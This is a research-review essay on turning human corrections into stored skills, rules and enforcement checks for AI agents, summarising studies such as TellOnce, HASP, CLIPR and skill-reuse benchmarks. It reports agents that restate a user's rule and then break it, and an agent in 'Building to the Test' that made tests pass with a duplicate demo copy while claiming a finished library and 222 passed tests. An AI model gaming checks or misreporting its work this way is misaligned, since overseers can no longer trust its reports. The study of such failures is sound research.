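To fill the library, 20 participants, seven of them new to robotics, watched a simulated robot arm and commented in their own words. They gave 224 corrections on 20 tasks, ranging from 2 for picking up a can to 37 for seasoning food. The robot then succeeded 78% of the time on five new simulated tasks, such as closing a bottle, without any corrections on those tasks. The next-best method, which succeeded 42% of the time, was evidently MEMO without merging, since Christie and colleagues credit merging with a 36-point improvement.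 Merging raised the success rate for pouring from a can from 40% to 100%, because without it the search kept returning irrelevant remarks.

The team also tested the library on a real robot arm with the same five tasks. This time people could give up to five corrections per attempt.

| Method | Success rate | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without merging | 84% | 2.20 |
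| DROC-V, which stores and retrieves individual corrections | 60% | 2.76 |
| π0.5, a neural network trained on demonstrations of the tasks | 12% | none |

On the real arm, each method had five trials for each of five tasks. MEMO succeeded in 22 of the 25 trials and the version without merging in 21, so merging mainly reduced the number of corrections people had to give. The larger gap between MEMO and DROC-V has several possible causes, since DROC-V also lacks the code templates and the general advice. The real-arm results are a better basis for comparing MEMO with DROC-V because the paper gives two different figures for DROC-V in simulation, 28% in the text and 40% in a caption.

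### Generalizing from a single remark

MEMO can compare many remarks before it generalizes, but ARCHITECT, described in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), often has only one remark to work from. In ARCHITECT, a coding agent writes the robot's program, and the user comments when the program fails. The agent uses the comment and a record of the run to repair the program, then saves the lesson as a skill. It reads every skill in the library before it writes the next program, so it does not have to search for the right one.

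In one example, the user told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, not to let go while the box was high enough to fall, and not to finish without letting go. The agent turned these instructions into a skill called "Guarded Place on Surface", which applies to any object and any surface of uncertain height. The code lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimeters, stops when it meets a resistance of 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. The agent also added its own advice, such as using a slightly higher force for soft surfaces.

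The agent kept all three of the user's demands in the rewrite and extended them from a pasta box to every object, and from a shelf to every surface. That is probably right for a cup but doubtful for a cream cake, and one correction isn't enough to determine which objects and surfaces the demands should cover.

Six people tested whether such skills carry over to a new task. They first corrected the robot as it placed a cup upright on a table, and the robot then had to place a pasta box upright on a shelf. It needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty library and 0.83 with the skills from the participant's earlier session. When nobody could correct the robot during the second task, it succeeded for four of the six participants with the skills and for none without them.

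Both failures came from participants who had given only one correction on the first task. All three who had given two or more succeeded. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If an unreliable grasp happens to work, nobody comments on it, and the library stores no lesson about grasping. The office agent's library will have the same kind of gap if no customer disputes an invoice in its first month.

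People's corrections also worked better than automatic ones. Across eight tasks, ARCHITECT succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts after an expert's corrections and in 30 of 80 after corrections from a vision-language model. For example, a person could see that the gripper was letting go too high because the robot had misjudged the distance, but the vision-language model often could not tell this from the images.

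### Testing a rule against the user's own decisions

Unlike DROC, MEMO and ARCHITECT, the CLIPR system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) checks a new rule against what the user wanted in other situations. CLIPR asks the user a few questions, writes the answers as numbered rules, and uses the rules to choose between options. The user then accepts each choice or names a better one. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, CLIPR asks another question and proposes a change to the rules. It adopts the change only if the new rules are at least as accurate as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

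Suppose the office user has accepted 20 ordinary reminders and rejected the one to Harlow. The old rules were right 20 times out of 21. A rule against reminders about disputed invoices gets all 21 right, so it passes. But a rule against all emails to customers with a dispute also gets all 21 right, even though it would block receipts, because none of the past decisions involved a receipt. The check can catch an overly broad rule only if the user has already judged a case that the rule gets wrong.

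Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested the check with a simulated user who gave deliberately misleading answers. CLIPR proposed 33 changes in response and rejected 25 of them. It accepted the other eight because they did not worsen results on the cases already judged.

The check also relies on preferences staying the same. If the user had accepted six reminders about disputed invoices before changing their mind at the seventh, the old rule would be right six times out of seven and the new one only once, so CLIPR would reject what the user now wants. Li and colleagues had each simulated user change their mind five times over four months, for example after an assistant's action had gone badly.

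Writing preferences as rules helped. GATE, an earlier method, uses similar questions but keeps the conversation unchanged and rereads it for each decision. The table compares GATE with writing rules on tasks with simulated users.

| Task | CLIPR | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to do in a kitchen | 83.3% | 64.0% |
| Deciding where household objects belong | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Choosing which object to fetch | 67.1% | 60.3% |

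The low scores for household objects suggest that a short list of rules works poorly when there are many separate preferences to learn. The simulated preferences were also simpler than most people's. In a study with 30 human participants, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of situations similar to its examples, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In less familiar situations the two were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Many rules written by one language model also worked with others, so a user could change models without repeating their corrections.

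Almost all participants (96.7%) agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, but an excerpt from the study suggests that they judged accuracy generously. When asked about drinks with a meal, a user answered, "Cold, always." CLIPR wrote "Always serve drinks cold", which would also apply to a morning coffee. The user then asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR changed the time to "after lunch". If this user has lunch at noon, the rule starts two hours too early.

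### What resists being written down

Some feedback is hard to turn into a rule. In the office, how firmly the agent should press a late payer might depend on how late the payment is, how large it is, how long the customer has been with the firm, and how badly the firm needs the money. With five levels for each factor, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* gives this as one reason much expertise stays tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully state it. The 2026 paper also argues that separate if-then rules cannot capture factors that continuously affect each other, and it points to the decades engineers spent trying to write down experts' knowledge as rules.

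But code can do more than list if-then rules. A function could give each of the four factors a number and add them up, so that a small change in one can offset a small change in another. That function would be easy to read, but few people could say whether loyalty should count for 0.3 or 0.4. The user could instead write "be gentle with long-standing customers" and let the model judge each case. That rule is also easy to read, but the model's weights determine what "gentle" means.

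Even experts apply written standards differently. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. The disagreement fell when inspectors reviewed each other's work, but not when more rules were added. This suggests storing examples of past decisions with a rule, including the Harlow email that prompted it.

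Physical skills can be just as hard to describe. In *Lifelong Robot Learning with Human Assisted Language Planners* (Parakh, Fong and colleagues, 2023), a user could tell the robot that it had picked up a mug by the rim. From this remark, the robot could recognize that it lacked a skill for grasping the handle, but people then had to teach it the grasp with five demonstrations.

A larger experiment suggests that when an agent turns feedback into skills, it loses more of what concerns judgment than of what concerns fixed procedures. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of 100 tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. After each task, an automatic evaluator gave the agent feedback, and the agent could write or revise a skill. Programs checked the answers where possible, and a language model with a scoring guide judged open-ended work.

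To isolate the effect of the skills, Guan and colleagues also ran agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback in their context window but could not write to a library. The researchers tested two models in three fields.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every task from scratch | 0.469 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback kept in context | 0.585 |
| The same, with a skill library | 0.582 |

The library made almost no difference on average, but its effect depended on the type of task. On tasks that required an exact answer, agents with a library did better in five of the six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, agents without one did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help with fixed procedures but may tie the agent too closely to earlier solutions when there is no single right answer. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, wrote more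 skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less, apparently because many were too specific to their original task.

### When users disagree

So far the office agent has had one user. Suppose it now has two who disagree, though neither is mistaken. The accounts clerk wants no reminders sent during a dispute, but the finance director wants one sent for every late invoice because the firm is short of cash.

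One solution is to keep each user's preferences separate. A prompt in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) makes the current user's preferences authoritative and treats other users' preferences as weak hints. This works for the agent's tone with each colleague, but not for the reminder, because the customer either receives one or does not. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents mistakenly applying one person's valid preference to a decision that also affects others.

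*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method for openly resolving disagreements between users. The method first checks for conflicts, such as an option that one person likes and another dislikes. It then builds a model of the users' preferences and their arguments, and uses that model to choose what the robot does.

MEMO instead resolves conflicting advice by favoring whatever matches code that worked. That is reasonable when two people disagree about how to open a door, because advice that matches code that opened the door is more likely to be right. It works poorly for a disagreement about reminders. The agent may have sent hundreds of reminders without a technical problem, but that would only show that it can send them. Its template for chasing late payments would come from code that sends a reminder for every late invoice. The clerk's correction contradicts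 that template, so a system that merged entries as MEMO does could discard the correction as faulty advice, even though the clerk never doubted that the agent could send reminders.

Other systems protect corrections better. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a stored requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) proposes letting users review entries before the system saves them, and edit or delete them later. The clerk could then notice that a correction had disappeared or become too broad. But if the finance director reviews entries for the whole office, the clerk's rule may never reach the library.

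## Whether agents use what they have stored

The agent may never act on the clerk's rule, even if the rule reaches the library with the right wording and exceptions. The second premise is that what people write governs what the agent does, and testing it requires distinguishing four events.

| Event | In the office | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | A file contains the rule about disputed invoices | The agent never opens the file |
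| Retrieved | The rule is in the context window while the agent chases invoice 4417 | The agent reads the rule and sends the reminder anyway |
| Followed | The model takes the rule into account and holds the reminder back | The model may decide differently next time |
| Enforced | Code outside the model blocks the reminder, whatever the model has decided | The reminder goes out by a route that the code does not cover |

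Someone who reads the library can confirm only that the rule is stored. The other three depend on what happens while the agent works.

### Why agents miss relevant skills

An agent sees only a skill's short description before choosing it, so correcting the skill's procedure doesn't help the agent find it. This problem is worse when a job needs several skills. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, calculate that an agent with a 60% chance of invoking each of four skills will invoke all four only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time, if the choices are independent.

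Agents fail to load needed skills more often when the library is large. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), adding 1,000 irrelevant skills to a library raised the share of runs in which the agent loaded no skill from 9.2% to 50.8%, and lowered the share of needed skills it loaded from 73.5% to 27.6%. Agents seldom loaded a wrong skill instead. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports the same pattern in small libraries, with most of the drop occurring as the library grows from one skill to ten. These failures are hard to notice because the agent does the job without the skill.

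Rates of use differ a lot between settings. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), even Claude Opus 4.6 read its available skills only about 20% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to use a particular skill largely solved that problem, although they still chose which of its steps to carry out. In *SkillAny* (2026), GPT-4.1 invoked learned skills in 31% to 56% of its steps on web tasks, perhaps because websites require the same few operations repeatedly.

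Retrieving a skill doesn't guarantee that it helps, and the obvious way of measuring the benefit can give the wrong answer. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, gave language models short programming problems and a library of nine general coding skills. On the problems where DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved a skill, its accuracy was 31.6 percentage points higher than on the problems where it did not. But it might have retrieved skills mainly on easy problems. Cho and Park therefore ran the same problems again without the library and calculated

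$$\text{effect} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

where n is the number of problems on which the model retrieved a skill, b is how many of those it solved only with the library, and c is how many it solved only without it. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the effect was −9.1 points, so the skills did more harm than good. In the same sample of 80 problems, six of the 13 models with enough data did worse with the skills they retrieved, five did better and two did equally well. These were general programming tips that a capable model may not need, whereas no model could guess an office's policy on disputes. Still, the comparison shows why a log full of retrievals is weak evidence that a library works.

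### Rules that agents read and still break

An office can avoid the retrieval problem for a few important rules by loading them at the start of every task, but the agent still has to follow them. TellOnce, the system that drops a requirement only when the user takes it back, includes a direct test of how often agents follow loaded rules.

Zhou and colleagues collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases in which they could match a correction from the user to an agent action that went against it. They used 19 of these cases to make 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files before finishing. The task descriptions left out the preferences under test, but the agents could draw on memories and rules from the other 123 cases. The table gives the average for six models.

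| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents broke almost half of the preferences even when they were shown every rule. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. Narrowing the list to the relevant rules didn't help, so having too much to read was not the problem. Typically, the agent acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in its plan, and then delivered work that broke it. Sometimes it recognized the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

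All the preferences came from one user, and a user with simpler preferences would presumably see higher scores in every condition. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. But the increase from 54.0% to 70.1% reflects two changes, because the rules in the last row had a more explicit form as well as checks.

### How a correction becomes a check

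TellOnce builds its checks in the background while the agent works.

1. It turns the correction into a rule by making the same five decisions as the systems described earlier. Any rule it proposes has to rest on the user's exact words.
2. It decides how to check the rule. An ordinary program can check a few simple kinds of rule that have no conditions or exceptions, such as a word limit. A language model checks rules that take interpretation. If no reliable check is possible, the rule stays in the library as advice, and if its meaning is unclear, the system sets it aside.
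3. It writes a specification of when the rule applies, what evidence the check needs, and what counts as a violation.
4. It makes up three to nine test cases, including some that comply, some that violate the rule, and at least one to which the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The check goes into use only if the labels agree and the check itself gets every case right. The system can revise a failed proposal for up to three rounds.
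5. On later tasks, the check can run before an action, after the agent produces a file, or before the agent delivers its reply. It can block the action or demand a revision. The agent gets up to three revision requests per user message and can appeal a judgment once per delivery.

For the rule about disputed invoices, these checks would be weaker than the check inside send_reminder(). Because the rule has a condition, TellOnce would use a language model to check it, and the model could misjudge a case. The checker would also need information on whether the customer disputes the invoice. Without it, the checker would return "unknown", and the agent would get a note but could still send the email. The version in the experiments could reject an action before it happened, but the released plugin for Claude Code runs its checks when the agent stops working, after the email has been sent.

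Many rules never get a check. In a separate test with 31 rules, TellOnce correctly built no checks for the 19 that could not be judged reliably from the available evidence. It produced fully validated checks for eight of the other 12. When Zhou and colleagues tested the language-model checker on 48 pieces of work, it judged 45 correctly.

### The violations that remain

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether corrections carried over to new tasks. Three simulated users, each with a fixed set of preferences, corrected the agents during a learning phase. After this phase, the researchers froze the libraries and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The test used 474 questions from 16 multi-step scenarios in ClawArena and 415 travel-planning questions from MemoryArena. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem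 was the best of the competing memory systems.

| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
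| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

For the two GPT models on ClawArena, well-written rules accounted for most of the improvement, and checks removed another 15 or 16 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about as much from the checks but little from the written rules. On the travel tasks, the written rules worked well alone, and the checks improved the result by at most 2.7 points. The agents did not get noticeably worse at the tasks themselves, where TellOnce stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method.

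Even with the full system, agents broke a preference on more than a third of the ClawArena questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on more than two-thirds. The measure is strict, because a single violation counts against the whole question, but a single violation can be enough to send a customer the wrong reminder.

There are two reasons for caution about the improvement. First, the users were simulated. In a comparison with records from five real researchers, the simulator was good at deciding when to object, but its objection matched the researcher's actual preference only 66.8% of the time. Second, a single model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote the rules, ran the checks and scored the results. When scoring, it was not told which system had produced the work, but if it tends to miss some kind of violation, it would probably do so in both checking and scoring.

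The checks also depend on retrieval. TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant to a task and runs their checks. With 47 rules in the library, it selected 93.3% of those that applied, and with 497 rules it selected 80.0%. In the experiments, it did not select rules again before each action, so if it missed a rule at the start, that rule's check could not stop the agent from sending an email.

### Libraries that systems built and did not reuse

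A check inside a function avoids much of this, but only if the agent calls the function. The agent may not call it, even if the function has passed a compression test.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for reuse in two systems with reported improvements in mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proven statements that can serve as steps in larger proofs. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to its published solutions, and only one of those appeared word for word in two solutions. The number rises to six if a matching name counts as reuse, but no lemma appeared in three solutions.

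The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to solve math problems and saves helper functions. When the researchers ran it again, it ended up with 15 functions and reused two of them. Those two contributed to three correct answers across 3,201 questions.

If the libraries went unused, something else must have improved the results. For LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues pointed to self-correction, because the system keeps retrying lemmas that failed. When they gave each problem its own store, so that nothing could carry over, the system solved only one fewer of 12 problems. For TroVE, they pointed to voting, because TroVE writes 15 programs for each problem and chooses the most common answer. With the library switched off and the number of programs unchanged, TroVE scored higher in three of the four subjects they tested.

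Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, repeated the LEGO-Prover analysis with three newer models and included the amount of computing used. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a stored lemma word for word, so the system was able to use its library. But no lemma appeared word for word in proofs of two different problems. The researchers also looked for adapted versions of stored lemmas and found that the model reused them only within single problems. The lemmas were apparently too specific to help with other problems.

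Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 to 14 times as much as an attempt by direct prompting. With equal numbers of attempts, GPT-4o solved 29.3% of one set of problems with LEGO-Prover and 23.1% with direct prompting. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover's figure fell to 23.8%, and the remaining gap was smaller than the variation between runs. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) likewise attributes TroVE's advantage to extra computing.

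These studies show that higher accuracy doesn't prove an agent uses its library, but they don't show that libraries are useless. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the math problems have too little in common, and Voyager's library did help in a new Minecraft world.

### Agents that rewrite their own functions

Current coding agents do reuse their own functions, but less and less as a project grows. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 75 chains of five programming tasks in real Python projects and tested four models on them, each with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Each task began with a fresh session, but the code from earlier tasks stayed in place. The description of each later task listed the functions the agent had already written and encouraged it to use them.

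For each task, Ma and colleagues used a reference solution to identify the earlier functions that the agent could sensibly build on, then measured the share of them that the agent's code called. The average share fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth. With every combination of model and harness, agents opened at least 98.9% of these functions during the task, so when they wrote other code instead of calling a function, it was rarely because they had overlooked it.

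Agents often rewrote functions they had already stored. The researchers counted a function as rewritten if the new code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions it calls. After the first task, 13.8% of the chains contained a rewritten function, and after the fifth, 50.8% did. Test results barely changed over the same period, so tests alone would not have revealed the duplicates.

How the agent learns about its earlier work makes a large difference. For one model, Ma and colleagues varied what the task description included.

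| Information about earlier functions | Share of them reused |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| A list of names, inputs, outputs and behavior | 67.8% |
| The complete source code | 29.2% |

The list also came with an instruction to reuse the functions, which the source code lacked, so the instruction may explain part of the gap. Still, the agent did no better with all the source code than with nothing. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' result with written rules, where access to the right information also left much of the problem unsolved.

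### Whether agents can write libraries that others use

Agents might reuse more if the functions were better designed. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, had one agent write a library from a list of required features, and then had three other models solve programming problems with it. Their benchmark has 15 library-design tasks and 242 problems in four programming languages. Each solution gets a score of

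$$\text{score} = q^2 \times \rho$$

where q is the share of tests it passes and ρ measures how simple it is compared with an expert's solution. A program that passes every test but is twice as large and complex as the expert's scores 1² × 0.5 = 0.5. The benchmark multiplies the average by 100.

Libraries written by Claude Opus 5.5, the best designer, scored 48.9, slightly above the 46.6 for established libraries written by people. Without a library, the score was 34.4. Nearly all of the difference came from simpler code, since the solutions passed between 84% and 87% of tests in every condition. Libraries written by DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.2, lower than using no library.

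Even with good libraries, the agents wrote far more code than the experts did. Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 solutions that were too long and failed some tests. In 64% of them, the extra code was mainly due to a library that was too rigid or took too much code to use. A missing feature was the main reason in only 14%. In a separate sample of code that agents had written to replace library features, 41% of the lines duplicated something that was in the library but was hidden or broken.

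Instructions also mattered. Given a minimal prompt to use a human-written library and keep its code short, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of trials. It tended to search for function names it expected, so it missed features it didn't know about. An office agent is therefore more likely to use a correction stored in a function with an obvious name and few required inputs. If send_reminder() can't add a personal note, the agent may write its own email code whenever a customer needs one, and that code won't include the dispute check.

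### Functions that change the agent's next action

Another approach is to run the stored code without waiting for the agent to call it. Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, describe HASP, in which each skill is a small program with two parts. One part decides whether the skill should act, given the agent's situation and the action it is about to take. The other part changes that action or adds a warning to the model's context. A simplified version for the office might be:

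```python
def should_activate(state, action):
    return action.name == "send_email" and state.invoice.disputed

def intervene(state, action):
    return replace_with("ask_user", "The customer disputes this invoice.")
```

At each step, the model proposes an action, and the harness picks out skills that might be relevant and runs the first part of each to see whether it activates. If a skill activates, the harness carries out the skill's revised action or adds its warning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a typical skill activated when the agent was about to answer a question without having read any source, and made it search first. About 65% of the interventions changed an action, and the rest added text.

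They tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Web search | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step agent without skills | 31.2% | 34.2% | 54.5% |
| Skills as text in the prompt | 20.5% | 32.8% | 61.2% |
| Skills as programs that intervene | 51.0% | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| The same, with another model helping to choose the skill | 56.2% | 38.8% | 68.7% |

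The contrast between advice and intervention is clearest in the web-search results. Ten of the 26 web-search skills could only insert a fixed reminder. When the researchers added those reminders to the programs, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on one web-search test and fell by 3.5 and 1.0 points on the other two. The gains in mathematics were small, and a stronger model might need less correction. The questions also had known answers, which questions about preferences usually lack.

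For a disputed invoice, the program above has an advantage over a check inside send_reminder() because it also covers emails that the agent sends with its general email tool. But it also blocks receipts. To let those through, the code would have to tell a receipt from a reminder. It could rely on a label that the agent attaches to each email or on a language model's reading of the text, but either could be wrong. People can therefore enforce a broad ban exactly, but enforcing the rule the clerk had in mind still takes some judgment.

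HASP also doesn't always enforce its skills. A skill can act only if the harness selects it as relevant. The system also limits how often a skill can change an action during a task, typically to twice, to keep the agent from getting stuck in a loop. With that limit, a dispute check would block two reminders and let the third through. These choices are sensible for improving search results, but a rule that must always hold needs a check that runs before every relevant action, with no limit on how often it can change one.

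Forcing the agent to obey a skill also makes a bad skill more harmful. In a version of HASP that trained the model and let the library grow, accuracy on web search was 60.3% when the system tested and reviewed new skills before adding them. It fell to 36.3% when the system added skills without these checks. With a library that did not grow, accuracy was 59.3%.

### What an unused library tells the overseer

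A fix stored in a function has no effect unless the agent calls that function. Suppose 20 disputed invoices fall due in a month, and the agent calls send_reminder() for 69% of its reminders, about the rate at which Ma and colleagues' agents reused their own functions by the fifth task. It handles the rest with new code that has no dispute check. If the model doesn't hold any of those back by itself, about six customers will get a reminder in error, even though the dispute check worked every time it ran.

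A manager who reads the library to learn how the agent treats disputes would not expect such reminders. The manager would be worse informed than with no library, because without one they would know to look at the emails. Testing the function would not reveal the problem, since the function is correct.

Coding agents have done something similar. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a reusable software library, and tests ran on a demonstration program that was supposed to use it. In some runs, the agent delivered a library but put a second copy of the features directly into the demonstration. The tests ran that copy and passed without using the library. One agent reported a finished set of components and 222 passed tests, but it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

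The manager needs to know which code ran, as well as what the library contains. It also helps to leave the agent fewer ways around the dispute check. If every customer email has to pass through one service that runs the check, the email gets checked whether the agent called send_reminder(), rewrote it or never opened the library. A skill's description can also change what the agent does, even if the agent never invokes the skill.

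## How one change to a library reaches many tasks

If every payment reminder goes through send_reminder(), one edit to that function corrects all the programs that call it, but it can also break tasks that were working. The third premise is that a change reaches the tasks it should and no others. How well anyone can check this depends on how the change gets from the library to a task.

### Three routes from the library to a task

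| Route | What changes the outcome | Tasks it can affect | How to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a shared function | The computer runs the new code | Those whose programs call the function, directly or through another function | Search the code for calls |
| Retrieval of a written skill | The model reads the new instructions | Those for which the agent loads the skill | Run sample tasks and log what the agent loads |
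| Presence of a description | The model reads a line or two about the skill | Potentially all, because the description is always in the prompt | Run tasks with and without the description |

People can trace only the first route exactly from the code. Suppose three programs call send_reminder(). One chases late payers, one sends month-end statements, and one answers customers who ask what they owe. A developer can find all three with a text search and read each program to see when it makes the call.

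Searching the files can't show which tasks will lead the model to load a written skill, because the model decides that as it works. A log can record each time the skill is loaded, but this information is only available afterwards. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a written skill has no behavior by itself, so any test of it also tests the model that reads it. The influence of a description is even harder to trace, because it can affect the model without leaving a log entry.

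*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles text and code differently. Groups of three agents explore separate Minecraft worlds and share what they learn. Every two game days, a language model merges and rewords the agents' written advice, which is acceptable because the advice only has to make sense to a reader. The system passes code between agents without rewriting it, because a small change could stop a program from working.

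### Shared functions and copied code

All the agents in OpenKAGE run the same stored version of a function, and only the agent that wrote it can revise it, so a revision reaches the whole group at once. If the office agent's three programs each had their own copy of the reminder code, all three copies would need fixing, and the user's complaint about Harlow would probably lead to a fix in only one. Ma and colleagues found that coding agents often make such copies.

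*SkillOps* (2026), a method for maintaining skill libraries, treats duplicate skills as faults. It looks for signs such as identical text and keeps the more useful of the duplicates. This works best before anyone repairs one of them. Once someone adds the dispute check to one copy of the reminder code, a search for text matching that copy will miss the two that still lack the check.

Sharing a function also has a drawback, because every caller comes to depend on how it behaves. *Authoring Agent Skills* calls this coupling. Suppose the program for late payers counts each call to send_reminder() as one reminder and passes the customer to a debt collector after three. That count was right when every call sent an email. Now, even though the dispute check works correctly, the program can count three reminders that were never sent and pass a customer with a legitimate complaint to a debt collector.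 That result is worse than the email the user objected to.

### What a fix cures and what it breaks

Suppose the office agent does 200 tasks in a month, and 60 of them use send_reminder(). Twenty of those 60 fail because the agent reminds a customer who is disputing the invoice. The other 40 succeed.

After the fix, 16 of the 20 failures disappear. The other four remain because the customers complained by phone and nobody marked their invoices as disputed. But six of the 40 tasks that used to succeed now fail. In four of them, the dispute is over but the accounting system still shows it as open. In the other two, the customer disputes only a delivery charge and would have paid the rest if asked.

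The net gain is 16 − 6 = 10 tasks, so the agent's success rate rises by 5 percentage points. A change that fixed ten tasks and broke none would raise it by the same amount, so the success rate doesn't show that the firm has stopped asking six customers for money they owe. Those six tasks are regressions, which means the agent solved them before the change and fails them after it.

In general,

$$\text{net gain} = n\,[\,f c - (1 - f)\, b\,]$$

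where n is the number of tasks that the change reaches, f is the share of them that failed because of the fault, c is the share of those failures that the fix cures, and b is the share of working tasks that it breaks. Here that is 60 × (⅓ × 0.8 − ⅔ × 0.15) = 10.

The formula shows why fixes for rare faults need more care. If the fault had caused only five of the 60 tasks to fail, the same fix would still cure four of them (80%), but it would break about eight of the other 55, leaving the office worse off.

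When a shared function changes, the developer can concentrate on the 60 tasks that run it and on anything that uses their results, knowing that the other 140 tasks never run the changed code. Nobody can rule out those 140 as confidently when the change is to a written skill.

### Skills that break working tasks

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted gains and regressions for whole libraries of written skills. A regression is a task that an agent solved without skills but failed with a library. Three agents each answered 94 questions about U.S. Treasury documents and did 392 spreadsheet tasks, once without skills and once with each of three libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs.

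Across the 18 combinations of agent, library and benchmark, the researchers found 553 gains and 324 regressions, so regressions offset 59% of the gains. Every combination had at least one regression. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Treasury questions, the library with the fewest gains (10) had the best net result because it broke only two tasks, while the library with the most gains (12) broke seven.

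Tank and Nama read the records of the runs and proposed three mechanisms.

1. **Osmosis.** A description changes the agent's behavior although the agent never opens the skill. One question asked for an average customs-duty rate. Without skills, the agent correctly answered 37.708%. With each of the three libraries it answered 38.757%, without opening a single skill. Some of the descriptions mentioned "revised" figures, and the agent apparently went looking for one.
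2. **Grounding displacement.** The skill's procedure leads the agent to the wrong input. Asked how much public-works spending had changed between 1934 and 1946, an agent without skills subtracted 407 from 549 and got 142. With a skill for navigating the documents, it read 949 in place of 549 and got 542.
3. **Verification displacement.** The procedure crowds out a check that the agent would otherwise have made on its answer. In one run, the agent calculated a percentage change correctly but reported it as negative, though the question asked for the absolute change. Tank and Nama count that case under grounding, which shows how hard the categories are to separate.

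They classified all 81 regressions on the Treasury questions.

| Mechanism | Regressions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding displacement | 59 | 72.8% |
| Osmosis | 14 | 17.3% |
| Grounding and verification together | 3 | 3.7% |
| Other | 5 | 6.2% |

The pattern varied between agents. Osmosis accounted for nine of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 13 regressions and none of GPT-5.4-mini's 37.

Descriptions also seem to help. On the spreadsheet tasks, the agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 opened a skill only 5% to 14% of the time, and 84% to 93% of its gains came in runs where it opened none. Tank and Nama conclude that descriptions help more often than they harm. But they applied a looser standard to gains. They counted every gain the agent made without opening a skill, but labeled a regression as osmosis only with further evidence, such as the same change under several libraries.

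The bigger limitation is that each agent did each task only once per condition. An agent that repeats a task with nothing changed will sometimes fail after succeeding or succeed after failing. These chance reversals add about equally to gains and regressions, which makes regressions appear to offset a larger share of the gains than they do. If 100 of each were due to chance, the remaining 224 regressions would offset 49% of the remaining 453 gains. In addition, at least 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions were grading errors that occurred because the grading software could not evaluate certain formulas.

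The net effects are also uncertain. With 18 comparisons, about one would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. After Tank and Nama corrected for this, only three of the 18 net effects remained significant, all improvements for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets. The proposed mechanisms rest on one author's reading of the records, without experiments that changed only a description or only a procedure. Because the study compares having a library with having none, it doesn't show how many tasks a single edit to an existing skill would break.

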